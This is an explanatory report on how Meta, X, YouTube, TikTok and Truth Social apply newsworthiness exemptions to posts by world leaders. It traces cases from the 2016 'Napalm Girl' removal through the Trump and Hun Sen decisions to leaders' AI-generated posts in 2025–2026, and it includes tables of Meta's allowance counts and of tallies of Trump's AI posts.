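# Newsworthiness exemptions for world leaders and AI-generated media

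## What a newsworthiness exemption is and what each platform's rule says

A newsworthiness exemption lets a social media platform leave up a post that breaks its content rules when the public has an interest in seeing it. It can protect a war photograph or a news clip, but the most disputed cases concern leaders (heads of state and government, ministers, and official government accounts). On August 30, 2026, US President Donald Trump posted a video of explosions on Truth Social, his company's platform, with a caption about Iran's oil hub Kharg Island "being blown to smithereens." Detection software indicated that the clip was most likely AI-generated, and several hours later there was no evidence of an attack, according to the Reuters report in Oman Observer's *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* (2026).

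The Kharg clip is an example of synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video generated or substantially altered with AI. Manipulated media is a broader category that also includes footage edited without AI or put in a false context. Provenance data, which is attached to a file and records where it came from and how it was edited, can help people recognize synthetic media. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) says that TikTok reads the metadata of the C2PA standard, which some AI tools and platforms embed in their files, and labels the content as AI-generated. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, it is also easier to dismiss authentic footage as fake. The benefit to someone who does this is called the liar's dividend.

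### How a leader's post passes through enforcement

TikTok's automated systems check each video before it appears. They remove clear violations, such as nudity, and send doubtful cases to human moderators. A video can be reviewed again if a user reports it or it gets many views. A minister's video of an alleged air strike is seldom clear-cut, so a moderator will usually have to decide.

A reviewer first decides whether the post breaks a rule. If it doesn't, nobody considers an exemption. If it does, the platform removes the post for most users, but sends a post that might qualify for an exemption to more senior staff. According to X's help page about public-interest exceptions, its global enforcement team passes an eligible post to the Trust & Safety team, which considers local context and the potential for offline harm and writes a recommendation. Senior leaders of Trust & Safety then decide.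 Meta's reviewers work through a list of factors before they escalate a post to the company's Content Policy team, according to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*.

Platforms usually have options besides keeping or deleting a post. They can put a warning screen in front of it, attach a label, restrict it to adults, or limit how widely it spreads. In a safety report for Singapore, X calls its approach "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" and presents it as a move away from only taking posts down or leaving them up. A leader with tens of millions of followers still has a large audience when a post's reach is limited, because people can go to the account directly.

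Exemptions also differ in how much weight the speaker's office carries. Under a presumptive exemption, the platform treats a politician's speech as newsworthy because of who is speaking, and needs a strong reason to remove it. Under case-by-case balancing, the office is only one of several factors. If a prime minister posts a slur against a minority, the post stays up under a presumptive exemption unless the danger is serious. Under balancing, it stays up only if what the public learns from it outweighs the harm, and the same test applies to a journalist who posts a recording of the slur.

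### Devices that resemble an exemption

People often confuse newsworthiness exemptions with several other arrangements that favor prominent speakers. The best known is cross-check, a system Meta started in 2013 that gives certain posts additional human review before the company acts against them, to prevent mistaken removals. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, reviewers apply the same Community Standards as they do to everyone else, and Meta enforces the rule if they confirm a violation. In October 2021, about 660,000 users and entities were on the lists that trigger one form of this review. The lists include politicians and government officials, and Meta aims for parity within a country, so if it lists one national ministry, it lists all of them.

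In practice, cross-check can act as a temporary exemption. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, explained that when a listed user's post appears to break the rules, Meta leaves it up until a human reviewer has examined it. For most people, Meta removes such a post immediately. The delay matters much more for a false video of a bombing, which may have most of its effect in the first hours, than for a post about an old quarrel.

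Meta also exempted politicians from its third-party fact-checking program, according to *Social Media Policies*, a comparison of platform rules by the US democracy organization States United. When fact-checkers debunked a post, Meta labeled it and reduced its distribution in the feed, on the view that such content was a problem but did not merit removal. The exemption therefore spared politicians' false claims a label and a loss of reach, but the claims would have stayed online even without the exemption. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. A note appears on a post when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta did not say whether politicians would be exempt from these notes, but States United infers that they are not.

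Exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic content, which YouTube shortens to EDSA, depend on how a video uses its material. A video that quotes a call for racial violence to condemn it can stay up, but the call on its own cannot, whoever makes it. These exceptions overlap with newsworthiness exemptions because YouTube and TikTok now include their public-interest wording in the same rules.

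### The rules in force

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its exemption the newsworthiness allowance. The company introduced it in October 2016, after worldwide criticism for removing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, and dates its current page November 12, 2024. Content from any source is eligible, including news outlets, politicians and private users. Meta assesses whether the content brings to light an imminent threat to public health or safety, and whether it gives voice to perspectives under debate in a political process. It also considers:

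- conditions in the country at the time, for example a war or an election campaign
- whether the post is about politics or government
- how the country is governed, and in particular whether journalists can work freely there

Meta may consider who the speaker is, but it states that "we do not presume that any person's speech is inherently newsworthy, including politicians." It weighs the factors case by case, which leaves a lot to judgment, and Meta itself calls newsworthiness "highly subjective." The page does not explain whether each factor favors leaving a post up or removing it. For instance, a free press could weaken the case for leaving up a leader's post, since journalists will report the statement anyway, or strengthen it, since journalists can rebut it.

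Meta weighs the public interest against the risk of physical, emotional or financial harm and of a direct threat to public safety. If leaving a post up presents such a risk, Meta removes it even if it has some news value. Meta's page doesn't list any category of content as ineligible, but States United reports that Meta does not consider the allowance for posts that promote violence or suppress voting. If the content is sensitive or disturbing, Meta shows users a warning screen and can limit the post to adults.

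Meta rarely grants newsworthiness allowances. From June 2024 to June 2025 it documented 44, of which 20 went to politicians. Three years earlier, the yearly total was 68, including 13 for politicians. The total has fallen by about a third, while the politicians' share has grown from roughly a fifth to nearly half. Six of the 44 were "scaled," meaning they could apply to something like a phrase wherever it appeared. Meta does not say how many allowances it refused, so the figures do not show how often it removes politicians' posts that break its rules.

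Meta's decisions in four published examples did not depend on whether a leader had fabricated the footage. Meta left up a video from the Ukrainian Defense Ministry that briefly showed a charred body, because it documented an ongoing war. It also left up a Brazilian deputy's post about film funding that included a nude scene from a well-known film. It allowed a video of soldiers beating prisoners of war, with a caption that identified the attackers as Azerbaijani, because the footage could help hold the perpetrators of serious crimes to account. It also allowed a slur audible in news footage of alleged police brutality in Colombia.

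X, formerly Twitter, falls between the two models because it restricts its exemption by office and then assesses each post. An account qualifies only if it is a "high profile account," a phrase that X does not define on the page, and represents a current or potential member of a government or legislature. That covers holders of elected or appointed leadership positions, candidates and nominees, and registered political parties, from the local to the supranational level. A journalist or a witness to an atrocity cannot use the exemption. X states that an eligible official may not post whatever they want, and it weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the public-interest value of each post.

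X is more likely to keep a post that addresses other officials or institutions as part of a public debate, concerns the public role of its author or target, adds significant context to geopolitical events, or has value as a public record. It is more likely to remove a post that could interfere with someone's fundamental rights or that calls for action that could harm a specific person or group. X also sorts its content rules by how readily it makes exceptions. Exceptions are unlikely for threats of violence, encouragement of self-harm, election manipulation and the publication of private information, and more likely for hateful conduct, harassment and graphic media.

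The harassment rule covers abusive posts that deny a mass killing took place, if X can verify the event. A minister who mocked the survivors of a massacre as liars could therefore break the rule and still have a fair chance of an exemption. Manipulated media is in neither group, so the page gives no guidance on how X would treat a leader who broke its rules on that subject.

X rules out few exemptions absolutely. It does "not anticipate" exceptions for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity or violent sexual assault, but it says it will remove posts that infringe copyright. It also continues to obey local law. When X grants an exemption, it hides the post behind a notice that the post breaks the rules but the company believes it should remain available. Users can click through to read it. X limits likes, reposts and sharing, and its algorithm does not recommend the post.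 The help page is undated, but X changed the policy in October 2023, and MobileSyrup reported that the company linked the changes to the war between Israel and Hamas.

YouTube has no exemption for people who hold public office. In a 2020 blog post, *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content*, it stated that it enforces its policies consistently, whatever the speaker's position. Any uploader can seek an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic (EDSA) content, and reviewers decide case by case. They first establish that the video breaks a rule, then look at what context it offers and where that context appears. For the most dangerous material, such as hate speech and graphic violence, YouTube requires the context to be in the video or audio itself, because a written description does not appear with the video when another site embeds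 it.

YouTube may also make exceptions "based on public interest," and its examples include parliamentary proceedings, campaign speeches, debates over government actions and graphic footage from active war zones. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) dates this addition to December 4, 2025. Much of the list describes the ordinary work of politicians, so the rule will often benefit them even though its wording doesn't favor them.

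YouTube's instructions to moderators have gone further than its public rule. According to training material described in The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), YouTube began allowing clips of candidates before the 2024 US election even when the candidates violated its policies. This is close to a presumptive exemption, though for candidates rather than leaders as such. The same material also raised a threshold that does not appear on the public page. YouTube had previously removed a public-interest video if a quarter of it broke the rules, but from December 18, 2024, it allowed up to half.

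YouTube lists content that may not receive an exception even with context, including child sexual abuse material, footage of sexual assault, decapitation, a perpetrator's own footage of a deadly attack, unmodified re-uploads of terrorist material, and private information such as home addresses. It may add a warning or an age restriction to videos it exempts. YouTube also says footage of fatal injuries is less likely to get an exception if an average viewer could not tell whether the violence was real or staged. It wrote this with drama in mind, but the same reasoning applies to AI-generated footage of a bombing.

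TikTok's current guidelines took effect on September 13, 2025, and its US operator filed them with California's attorney general in April 2026. TikTok may leave up violating content that is in the public interest, in categories that include documentary, educational, medical or scientific, counterspeech, satirical and artistic material. Any user's post can qualify, and reviewers consider whether it raises awareness or challenges harmful behavior. A leader's sincere but false statement doesn't fit easily into any of the named categories, but TikTok's definition of public interest also covers topics that improve deliberation on matters of "broad collective significance," which gives reviewers some discretion. TikTok makes no exception for content that could cause extreme harm, such as explicit imagery of child abuse. It may also add a warning screen or context label to an exempted video, or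 exclude the video from the For You feed, its stream of recommended videos.

TikTok can remove posts by governments, politicians and parties under the same rules as everyone else's, but it penalizes their accounts differently. For repeated, less serious violations that might get another user banned, it may instead temporarily keep the account's content out of the For You feed and followers' feeds or, in limited circumstances, stop the account from posting for a time. After a serious violation, it may ban the account immediately.

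Truth Social's terms, by contrast, give the company almost unlimited discretion. They let the site ban "any person for any reason or no reason," as quoted in a Truthout report on the suspension of users who had discussed the congressional hearings on the January 6 attack. *Truth Can't Handle the Truth*, a report by the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, describes the terms as more restrictive than those of any other major platform. The 2021 version also barred users from misleading the site or other users, according to TIME. Truth Social leaves itself no discretion over child sexual exploitation, for which a 2022 policy promises immediate suspension and deletion of the account.

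A company with that much discretion does not need an exemption to leave a leader's post up, because nothing obliges it to act. The terms also list no factors that an outsider could use to predict or contest a decision about a president's video. Trump Media & Technology Group, which owns the platform, set it up as a "free-speech haven," "anchored by Donald Trump's restored social media account," according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Media Weighs Spin-Off for Social Platform Truth Social* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company was considering spinning off Truth Social into a separate business.

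### When a leader needs no exemption

A newsworthiness exemption matters only when a post breaks a platform's rules. If a platform leaves up deceptive AI content no matter who posts it, a leader does not need an exemption to post it, and abolishing the exemption would not get it removed.

Meta comes closest to this position. In *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, Čejková (2026) compared successive versions of Meta's misinformation policy and found that in July 2024 the company moved its section on manipulated media from misinformation it removes to content it gives an informative label. (States United's summary still gives the older removal rule, but Čejková worked from the dated versions themselves.) Meta still removes some falsehoods on other grounds, including risk of physical harm. That rule might cover a fabricated video of a strike that sent people fleeing toward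 real danger, and the newsworthiness allowance would then become relevant. A fabricated video that only deceived viewers about the course of a war would at most get a label.

X may add a "Manipulated media" label to images or video that someone has significantly and deceptively altered or fabricated. In May 2026 the official White House account on X shared Trump's AI-generated images of American forces destroying Iranian targets, which drew 2.1 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Posts AI Images of Iranian Ships and Aircraft Being Destroyed*. X's exemption clearly covers this kind of account. But the images, one of which was captioned "Lasers: Bing, Bing, GONE!!!", probably didn't deceive enough people to break a rule against deceptive media, in which case no exemption was needed.

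YouTube and TikTok have rules that such content is more likely to break. YouTube bars certain technically manipulated content that poses a serious risk of egregious harm. States United says YouTube's examples include videos that fabricate events or make it appear that a government official is dead. YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* allow public-interest exceptions to that kind of ban. YouTube would therefore have to decide whether a leader's fake battle scene posed a grave enough risk to violate the rule and, if so, whether the public interest justified an exception.

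TikTok sets the lowest threshold for a violation. It requires a clear label on realistic AI-made scenes and does not allow AI-generated content that "misleads about matters of public importance," according to the policy text saved by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to platforms' terms. A realistic clip of an attack that never happened, presented as news, would appear to break that rule no matter who posted it. A leader would therefore need an exception to keep the clip on TikTok, but could usually post it on Facebook without one. Meta would have to change its rule on manipulated media before it removed most of leaders' deceptive AI videos, because most of them stay up without the newsworthiness allowance.

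## How platforms treated leaders' posts from 2016 to 2025

Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) created its newsworthiness exemption after a dispute over a war photograph. In September 2016 it removed copies of Nick Ut's 1972 picture of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, under its rules on nudity. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted the picture in protest, and Facebook deleted her post as well. After an international outcry, it restored the photograph on September 9 and announced the exemption the next month. Newsday later called the exemption a "loophole" and pointed out that the photograph had little in common with the politicians' posts the exemption came to cover.

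Facebook's reviewers did not treat Solberg's post differently because she was prime minister. But over the next three years, both Twitter and Facebook began treating high office as a reason to leave posts up.

### Twitter and Facebook write rules for leaders

On January 2, 2018, Trump tweeted that his nuclear button was bigger and more powerful than North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's. Critics asked why Twitter's ban on violent threats did not apply to him. Twitter replied three days later that removing a world leader's controversial tweets would hide information people should be able to see and debate, and would not silence the leader. The statement set no criteria, and users still could not tell whether Twitter had exempted a given tweet from its rules or thought the tweet complied with them.

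Twitter acknowledged in June 2019 that "it wasn't clear when and how we made those determinations" about exempting tweets. It introduced the click-through notice that X still places over exempted posts. According to Fortune (2019), the notice applied only to verified accounts of government officials and candidates with more than 100,000 followers. Staff from the legal, public policy, regional and Trust and Safety teams decided together which tweets to exempt. According to Adgully's *Twitter updates controversial tweets policy*, they considered how severe the harm could be, whether the tweet would help people hold the official accountable, and whether the public could learn of the statement elsewhere. Twitter also kept exempted tweets out of safe search, the Explore tab and recommended notifications. In October 2019 it stopped users from liking, replying to or retweeting exempted tweets, though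 users could still quote them.

Facebook debated its newsworthiness rule at an internal meeting on July 30, 2019. The slides, published as *Product Policy Forum* (2019), compare three options: continue to weigh each post, allow everything politicians say, or presume that their posts are newsworthy unless the risk of harm outweighs the public interest. Staff recommended the third option but noted that people might see it as a privilege for the powerful rather than a way to hold them to account. By weighing each post, Facebook had made only five allowances for politicians worldwide so far that year.

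Facebook had consulted 63 outside experts, journalists and groups. They thought the case for an exemption was strongest for high-level, elected politicians acting as representatives, and they wanted Facebook to add context to exempted posts. Nick Clegg (2019), then the company's head of global affairs, announced in *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech* that Facebook would treat politicians' speech as newsworthy content that should "as a general rule, be seen and heard." This exemption was not limited to senior or elected politicians, but it did not cover advertising or speech that endangered people.

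The advertising exception required political ads to meet the Community Standards, but Facebook did not send politicians' ads to fact-checkers. Within weeks, the Trump campaign was running a video about Joe Biden and Ukraine that included a claim Facebook's fact-checking partners had ruled false, according to Popular Information's *Facebook says Trump can lie in his Facebook ads*. The outlet also found that Facebook had quietly rewritten its rule on misinformation in ads shortly before.

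Clegg said that fact-checkers would not review politicians' own statements, but that if a politician shared a link, photo or video that fact-checkers had already debunked, Facebook would demote it and show their findings. A president therefore had more protection when he repeated a false claim in his own words than when he shared a doctored video that had already been debunked.

### Edited video before AI

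In May 2019 someone slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she sounded drunk. YouTube removed the video. Facebook left it up and reduced its distribution after fact-checkers rated it false, but Facebook's Nick Clegg conceded that "too many people saw it before we took action." Trump did not share the slowed video, but the same week he tweeted a television montage of Pelosi's pauses and stumbles.

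In January 2020 Facebook banned some AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said. The ban did not cover conventional editing, so it would not have applied to either Pelosi clip. Twitter's rule, which took effect that March, covered deceptive editing by any method and usually called for a label.

Twitter first used its "manipulated media" label within days of the rule taking effect, on a clip that White House social media director Dan Scavino had posted and Trump had retweeted. Biden seemed to say in the clip that "we can only re-elect Donald Trump," but it cut him off in the middle of a sentence about what would happen if Democrats fought among themselves. In June 2020 Twitter put the same label on a video that Trump tweeted himself, in which a fake CNN banner presented footage of two toddlers as a story about a "racist baby." Twitter did not need a newsworthiness exemption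 to leave these tweets up, because its rule allowed it to label manipulated media instead of removing it.

The closest precedent for synthetic media about atrocities is an illustration tweeted in November 2020 by Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry. It realistically depicted an Australian soldier holding a knife to an Afghan child's throat. An official Australian inquiry had just found credible evidence that special forces soldiers unlawfully killed 39 Afghans, but the scene was invented. Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, demanded the image's removal. Twitter left it up and marked it as sensitive, but did not disclose that an artist had composed it.

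Labels also drew objections from governments. In May 2021, Twitter marked a tweet by Sambit Patra, a spokesman for India's ruling party, as manipulated media. The Indian government asked the company to remove the label, and police visited its offices.

### The "looting" post and the pandemic

In May 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, Trump wrote on Twitter and Facebook that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts." Twitter decided that the tweet glorified violence and put it behind the public-interest notice. It did the same when the official White House account repeated the text. Facebook left Trump's post up without a notice.

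Facebook left Trump's post up without a warning label. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, explained that the company read the reference to the National Guard as a warning that the state might use force, which people needed to know about. Facebook did not use its newsworthiness exemption, however, because it had concluded that the post broke no rule. Twitter decided that the post did break a rule but left it up under its own exemption. Unlike Facebook, it told readers about the violation and limited how far the post could spread. In June 2020, after employees and advertisers protested, Zuckerberg said that Facebook would start labeling posts that it left up because they were newsworthy.

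Both companies were quicker to remove posts about COVID-19. In March 2020 Twitter deleted two posts by Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, that showed him meeting supporters and questioning isolation measures. Facebook and Instagram then removed a video in which he said that the drug hydroxychloroquine was working everywhere. In August 2020 Facebook removed a post by Trump under its COVID-19 policy. In October 2021 Facebook and YouTube took down a broadcast in which Bolsonaro falsely linked COVID-19 vaccines to AIDS, and YouTube suspended his channel for a week. In these cases the companies could cite a specific health rule and advice from public health authorities, so they did not have to interpret an ambiguous threat.

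### The January 2021 suspensions

On January 6, 2021, while rioters were inside the US Capitol, Trump posted a video on Facebook and Instagram. It told them to go home, but also that the election was "stolen" and that "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video after 80 minutes. Shortly after 6 p.m. he posted a statement that called the rioters "great patriots," which Facebook removed within eight minutes. It blocked him for 24 hours, and the next day it extended the block indefinitely. Twitter locked his account on January 6 and banned him permanently two days later, and YouTube suspended his channel the following week. (Trump sued all three companies, which later settled.)

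Facebook asked the Oversight Board to review its decision. *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021) upheld the suspension but rejected the indefinite term, because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty and Facebook had set no criteria for ending it. A statement submitted on Trump's behalf argued that both posts called for peace and that no reasonable observer could see them as incitement. The Board judged the calls for peace "seemingly perfunctory" beside his praise for people who were still rioting. It also considered that he had 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram, and that a president's words carried particular authority with them.

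A minority of the Board wanted Trump's penalty to reflect his earlier "looting" post and his references to the "China Virus." The majority declined to comment on these posts, so the Board never ruled on the "looting" post, the most disputed one that Facebook had left up.

According to figures disclosed in the case, Facebook had removed five of Trump's posts for violations before the riot, three of them in the preceding year, without restricting the account. Only the COVID-19 post had led to a strike, and Facebook did not explain why the others had not. Reviewers or automated systems had marked another 20 posts as violations, but Facebook later decided that they complied with its rules. It told the Board that it had never applied the newsworthiness allowance to Trump's posts.

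That last statement was wrong. Facebook (2021) disclosed a month later that it had granted one allowance, for a video of an August 15, 2019 rally in New Hampshire where Trump mocked a man in the crowd for his weight. The insult broke its bullying rules, but it was a small part of a long campaign speech that news outlets were sharing widely. The video was posted a month before Clegg announced the presumption. If Facebook's corrected record is complete, the presumptive exemption never kept up any post by Trump, the politician most closely associated with it. His other disputed posts stayed up because Facebook found that they broke no rule.

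Facebook also told the Board that it had "never had a general rule that is more permissive" for political leaders. That is hard to reconcile with Clegg's 2019 speech, in which he said Facebook generally allowed politicians' speech "even when it would otherwise breach our normal content rules."

In June 2021 Facebook withdrew the presumption and returned to case-by-case balancing. It accepted 15 of the Board's 19 recommendations in full. It suspended Trump for two years from January 7, 2021, after which it would consult experts on whether the risk to public safety had receded (Clegg, 2021, *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years*). Facebook had treated high office as a reason for leniency in 2019, but it now created longer suspensions for public figures who incited or celebrated ongoing violence, lasting between one month and two years instead of the usual maximum of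 30 days.

Webb (2021), writing for the progressive watchdog Media Matters, argued that withdrawing the presumption would do little because Facebook still exempted politicians from fact-checking. Facebook's record with Trump partly supports this criticism, since withdrawing the presumption could not have affected the 20 posts that Facebook had found broke no rules.

### Cross-check and delayed removals

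Leaders also benefited from cross-check, the additional review described above. A confidential 2019 internal review found widespread favoritism toward users on its list and called it "not publicly defensible." It concluded that "these people can violate our standards without any consequences," as quoted in Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*. The Wall Street Journal revealed the internal review in 2021, and Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice.

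In December 2022 the Oversight Board reported that the delay averaged more than five days. Although the exemption was formally open to everyone, listed users such as ministers also had a better chance of getting one, because their posts went to staff who could apply all of Meta's exceptions. Posts by ordinary users, including witnesses to attacks, seldom reached anyone with that authority.

The Board concluded that Meta had structured cross-check mainly to satisfy business concerns. It made 32 recommendations, including that Meta hide the most serious apparent violations during review and publicly mark the accounts of listed state actors and candidates. Meta agreed to separate business partners from users listed for human rights reasons where it could. It refused to let people apply for listing or to require listed users to make an extra commitment to follow its rules, partly because that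 would mean disclosing who was on the lists. Meta could not say whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate. It had told the Board in 2021 that it had no system for comparing error rates, so its main justification for delaying enforcement remained untested.

### Hun Sen's threats

The Board's most direct ruling on the newsworthiness allowance concerned Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, who had been in power since 1985. On January 9, 2023, he streamed a 101-minute speech on Facebook, where he had about 14 million followers. He told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the legal system and "a bat," and spoke of sending "gangsters" to their homes. The video drew about 600,000 views.

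According to the Oversight Board's *Cambodian prime minister* (2023), three users reported the video five times. Meta's automated systems closed the reports without human review, and on appeal two reviewers found no violation. On January 18, Meta's specialists found that the video did violate Meta's rules, but they granted it a newsworthiness allowance. They reasoned that the threats took up only a few minutes of a speech mostly about government, that an election was approaching, and that local media had not reported the threats. They concluded that Cambodians had an interest in a warning about what their government might do. Meta also considered the threats unspecific and did not see violence as imminent.

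The Board rejected this reasoning in June 2023. Voice of Democracy, one of the outlets Meta cited as having covered the threats, was based in Cambodia until the government shut it down. Most Cambodians already knew that members of the regime made such threats. Hun Sen had also posted the video on his own page, where it could intimidate people directly, and Human Rights Watch had linked several attacks on opposition members to the speech. The Board's main objection was that a government could make its own posts more newsworthy by closing the independent press. It held that the public interest could never outweigh the harm when a public figure used the platform to incite violence directly, since journalists could report the threat instead.

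Meta had to remove the video because the Board's rulings on individual posts are binding. The Board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen for at least six months was not binding, and Meta declined to follow it. In Meta's *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* (2023), the company said it had designed its long suspensions for time-limited crises. It argued that in a country where repression was continuous, a suspension might never end, and Cambodians would lose access to information from their leaders. Critics quoted in VOA Khmer's *Meta's Decision on Hun Sen Skewered as 'Failure' to Deter Violence* said the decision failed to deter violence.

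Meta's concern about endless suspensions followed from the Board's objection in the Trump case. But Meta's solution treated a leader whose threats were part of a lasting pattern more leniently than one whose posts coincided with a single riot. Meta also said it would consider stating that direct incitement was ineligible for a newsworthiness allowance, but the Meta page dated November 2024 does not include that statement.

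### Were leaders treated unevenly?

Critics accused platforms of several kinds of unfairness, and the evidence for them varies. Meta's internal review and the Oversight Board's findings on cross-check strongly support the claim that leaders got better treatment than ordinary users.

The dispute over party bias is harder to settle. Trump's supporters saw the suspensions as proof of hostility to conservatives, while others thought Facebook had been too afraid of conservatives to enforce its rules. One person quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020) summed up the company's view of Republicans as "Tell them 'yes' or they will hurt us." Media Matters counted attacks or harmful misinformation in about 24% of Trump's Facebook posts between January 1, 2020, and January 6, 2021, and Facebook removed only a handful. Many attacks and falsehoods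 do not violate Facebook's rules, so this gap does not prove that it ignored them. The unexplained lack of strikes for posts that Facebook itself had found in violation is better evidence of leniency.

Trump's supporters also asked why Twitter had banned him while Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, could still tweet. Khamenei had repeatedly called for the elimination of Israel. In July 2020 a Twitter representative told an Israeli parliamentary committee that "foreign policy saber-rattling" generally did not break the company's rules. Trump had benefited from the same approach when he threatened North Korea. Twitter was stricter with Khamenei on health, and in January 2021 it removed his claim that American and British vaccines were untrustworthy. The type of rule explains these outcomes better than the leader's nationality or politics. Even so, treating foreign threats more leniently than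 domestic incitement favors leaders whose targets live abroad.

Penalties were less consistent. In March 2021 Facebook froze the page of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, for 30 days over repeated COVID-19 misinformation, though it had imposed no restriction on Trump's page after five violations. In November 2021 Meta removed a post in which Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, urged citizens to take up arms and "bury" the rebels advancing on the capital, yet it granted Hun Sen an allowance 14 months later. In February 2024 it removed Khamenei's Facebook and Instagram accounts under its policy on dangerous organizations and individuals. These cases all made the news, so they do not show how platforms handled leaders' posts in general.

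### Meta's published counts

Facebook promised in 2021 to publish the rare instances in which it used the newsworthiness allowance, but Meta has published yearly totals and a few examples. The shares below are calculated from Meta's figures, which run from June 1 to June 1.

| Period | Allowances | For politicians | Politicians' share | Scaled allowances |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021–22 | 68 | 13 | 19% | Not published |
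| 2022–23 | 69 | 9 | 13% | 17 |
| 2023–24 | 32 | 14 | 44% | 6 |
| 2024–25 | 44 | 20 | 45% | 6 |

Over the four years, Meta documented 213 allowances, 56 of them (26%) for politicians. Politicians' share jumped in 2023–24 mainly because allowances for everyone else fell from 60 to 18, while those for politicians rose from 9 to 14. Politicians' allowances rose again the following year, to their highest number so far. Meta has not explained either change.

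Meta published the figures each August from 2022 to 2025. As of September 23, 2026, its page had no figures for the year to June 2026, the first full reporting year after its January 2025 changes.

The totals are tiny for a company that told the Oversight Board it made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. But they do not measure how often leaders' violating posts stay up. A scaled allowance counts once, however many posts it covers. The totals also leave out posts that Meta found did not break its rules, such as the "looting" post, and the days a post stays online during cross-check.

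The rise in politicians' allowances from 9 to 20 is also hard to interpret without figures for refusals. Meta's staff could have become more lenient, or politicians could have broken the rules more often. Meta does not break the figures down by country, party or rule, and it puts a president in the same category as a local politician. Only two of its four published examples came from a politician or a government account. Without the other posts, nobody outside the company can check whether it treats governments and their opponents alike.

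Data on penalties are also limited. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta marked as complete the Board's recommendation to publish data on account restrictions by region and country. It cited figures from its regulatory reports for the European Union, which do not cover countries such as Cambodia or Brazil.

### Meta's 2025 changes and Twitter under X

By the time Meta revised its rules in January 2025, Trump was back on all the major platforms. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X, restored Trump's account that November after polling users. Meta and YouTube restored his accounts in early 2023. Meta at first made him subject to heavier penalties for new violations, but it dropped them in July 2024, saying that voters should be able to hear from presidential nominees on the same basis.

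Meta kept the newsworthiness allowance in its changes of January 7, 2025, but reduced the number of posts that might need one. It relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity, and limited proactive automated enforcement mostly to severe violations, relying on user reports for the rest. A minister's insult to migrants that would previously have required an allowance might now comply with the rules, and so would not appear in the yearly count of allowances. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticized Meta for making the changes hastily.

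When Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes in the United States, it also stopped demoting debunked videos that politicians shared. In a post about the 2026 midterm elections, Meta (2026) said that adults in the United States could sign up to contribute to Community Notes if they had an account in good standing that was more than six months old and a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. The change did not automatically apply elsewhere. In a report on its European services in the second half of 2025, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating how its practices there should change. Meta also said in *Our Approach to Political Content* that, after several years of testing other approaches, it would treat political content more like other content when ranking posts.

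X kept Twitter's public-interest exception but changed who could qualify. In January 2021, Twitter's rule limited exceptions to "elected and government officials," while X's rule also covers candidates and parties. X also replaced the 100,000-follower threshold that Twitter used in 2019 with a "high profile" test, which it does not define. The rule therefore doesn't make clear whether X would consider a notice for an official with 20,000 followers, who would have been ineligible for one in 2019.

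## AI-generated posts by leaders and governments since 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025, the month Meta relaxed its rules, and his administration soon made synthetic media part of its everyday communication. In *The AI president*, an analysis for the US fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) called it the first White House to do so. Governments and parties in Israel, Iran and India have also published AI-made images and video, for purposes ranging from jokes to war propaganda.

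These posts raise different problems, depending on what a viewer could wrongly believe after seeing one. They fall into four kinds:

- **Open fantasy or satire** shows something that almost nobody would take for real, such as a president with superpowers. Critics usually object to the insult or the vanity, not to deception.
- **Promotion of a disputed policy** pictures the results a leader promises or warns of. Viewers know the scene has not happened, but it can mislead them about what the policy would do.
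- **Altered records of real events** change or invent footage of something that did take place. They can falsify the evidence of an arrest or an air strike.
- **False reports of events** present something that did not happen as though it had. People may act on them before anyone can check.

Some AI-generated posts combine jokes with false claims. Trump's most shared AI post of 2025, as of late October, was a September 29 video that users reshared 19,400 times on Truth Social. It put a sombrero and a handlebar mustache on Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, and made Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, appear to say "Nobody likes Democrats." The costume marked the video as a joke, but Tuquero found that it also promoted Republicans' serious but false claim that Democrats had shut down the government to get free health care for illegal immigrants.

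### How many AI posts Trump has shared

Several news organizations have counted the AI posts on Trump's Truth Social account. The New York Times' *How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery* (2025) goes back to late 2022, when he was out of office, while Tuquero started with Trump's second inauguration. *Inside Donald Trump's AI slopaganda machine* (2026), a Financial Times analysis republished by the Irish Times, covers 2026 up to late May. Raw Story, a site critical of Trump, covered a single Sunday in *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026).

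| Count | Period | AI posts found |
|---|---|---:|
| The New York Times | Late 2022 to October 2025 | At least 62 |
| Tuquero | January 20 to October 23, 2025 | 36 |
| The Irish Times | January to late May 2026 | At least 75 |
| Raw Story | July 26, 2026 | More than 40 |

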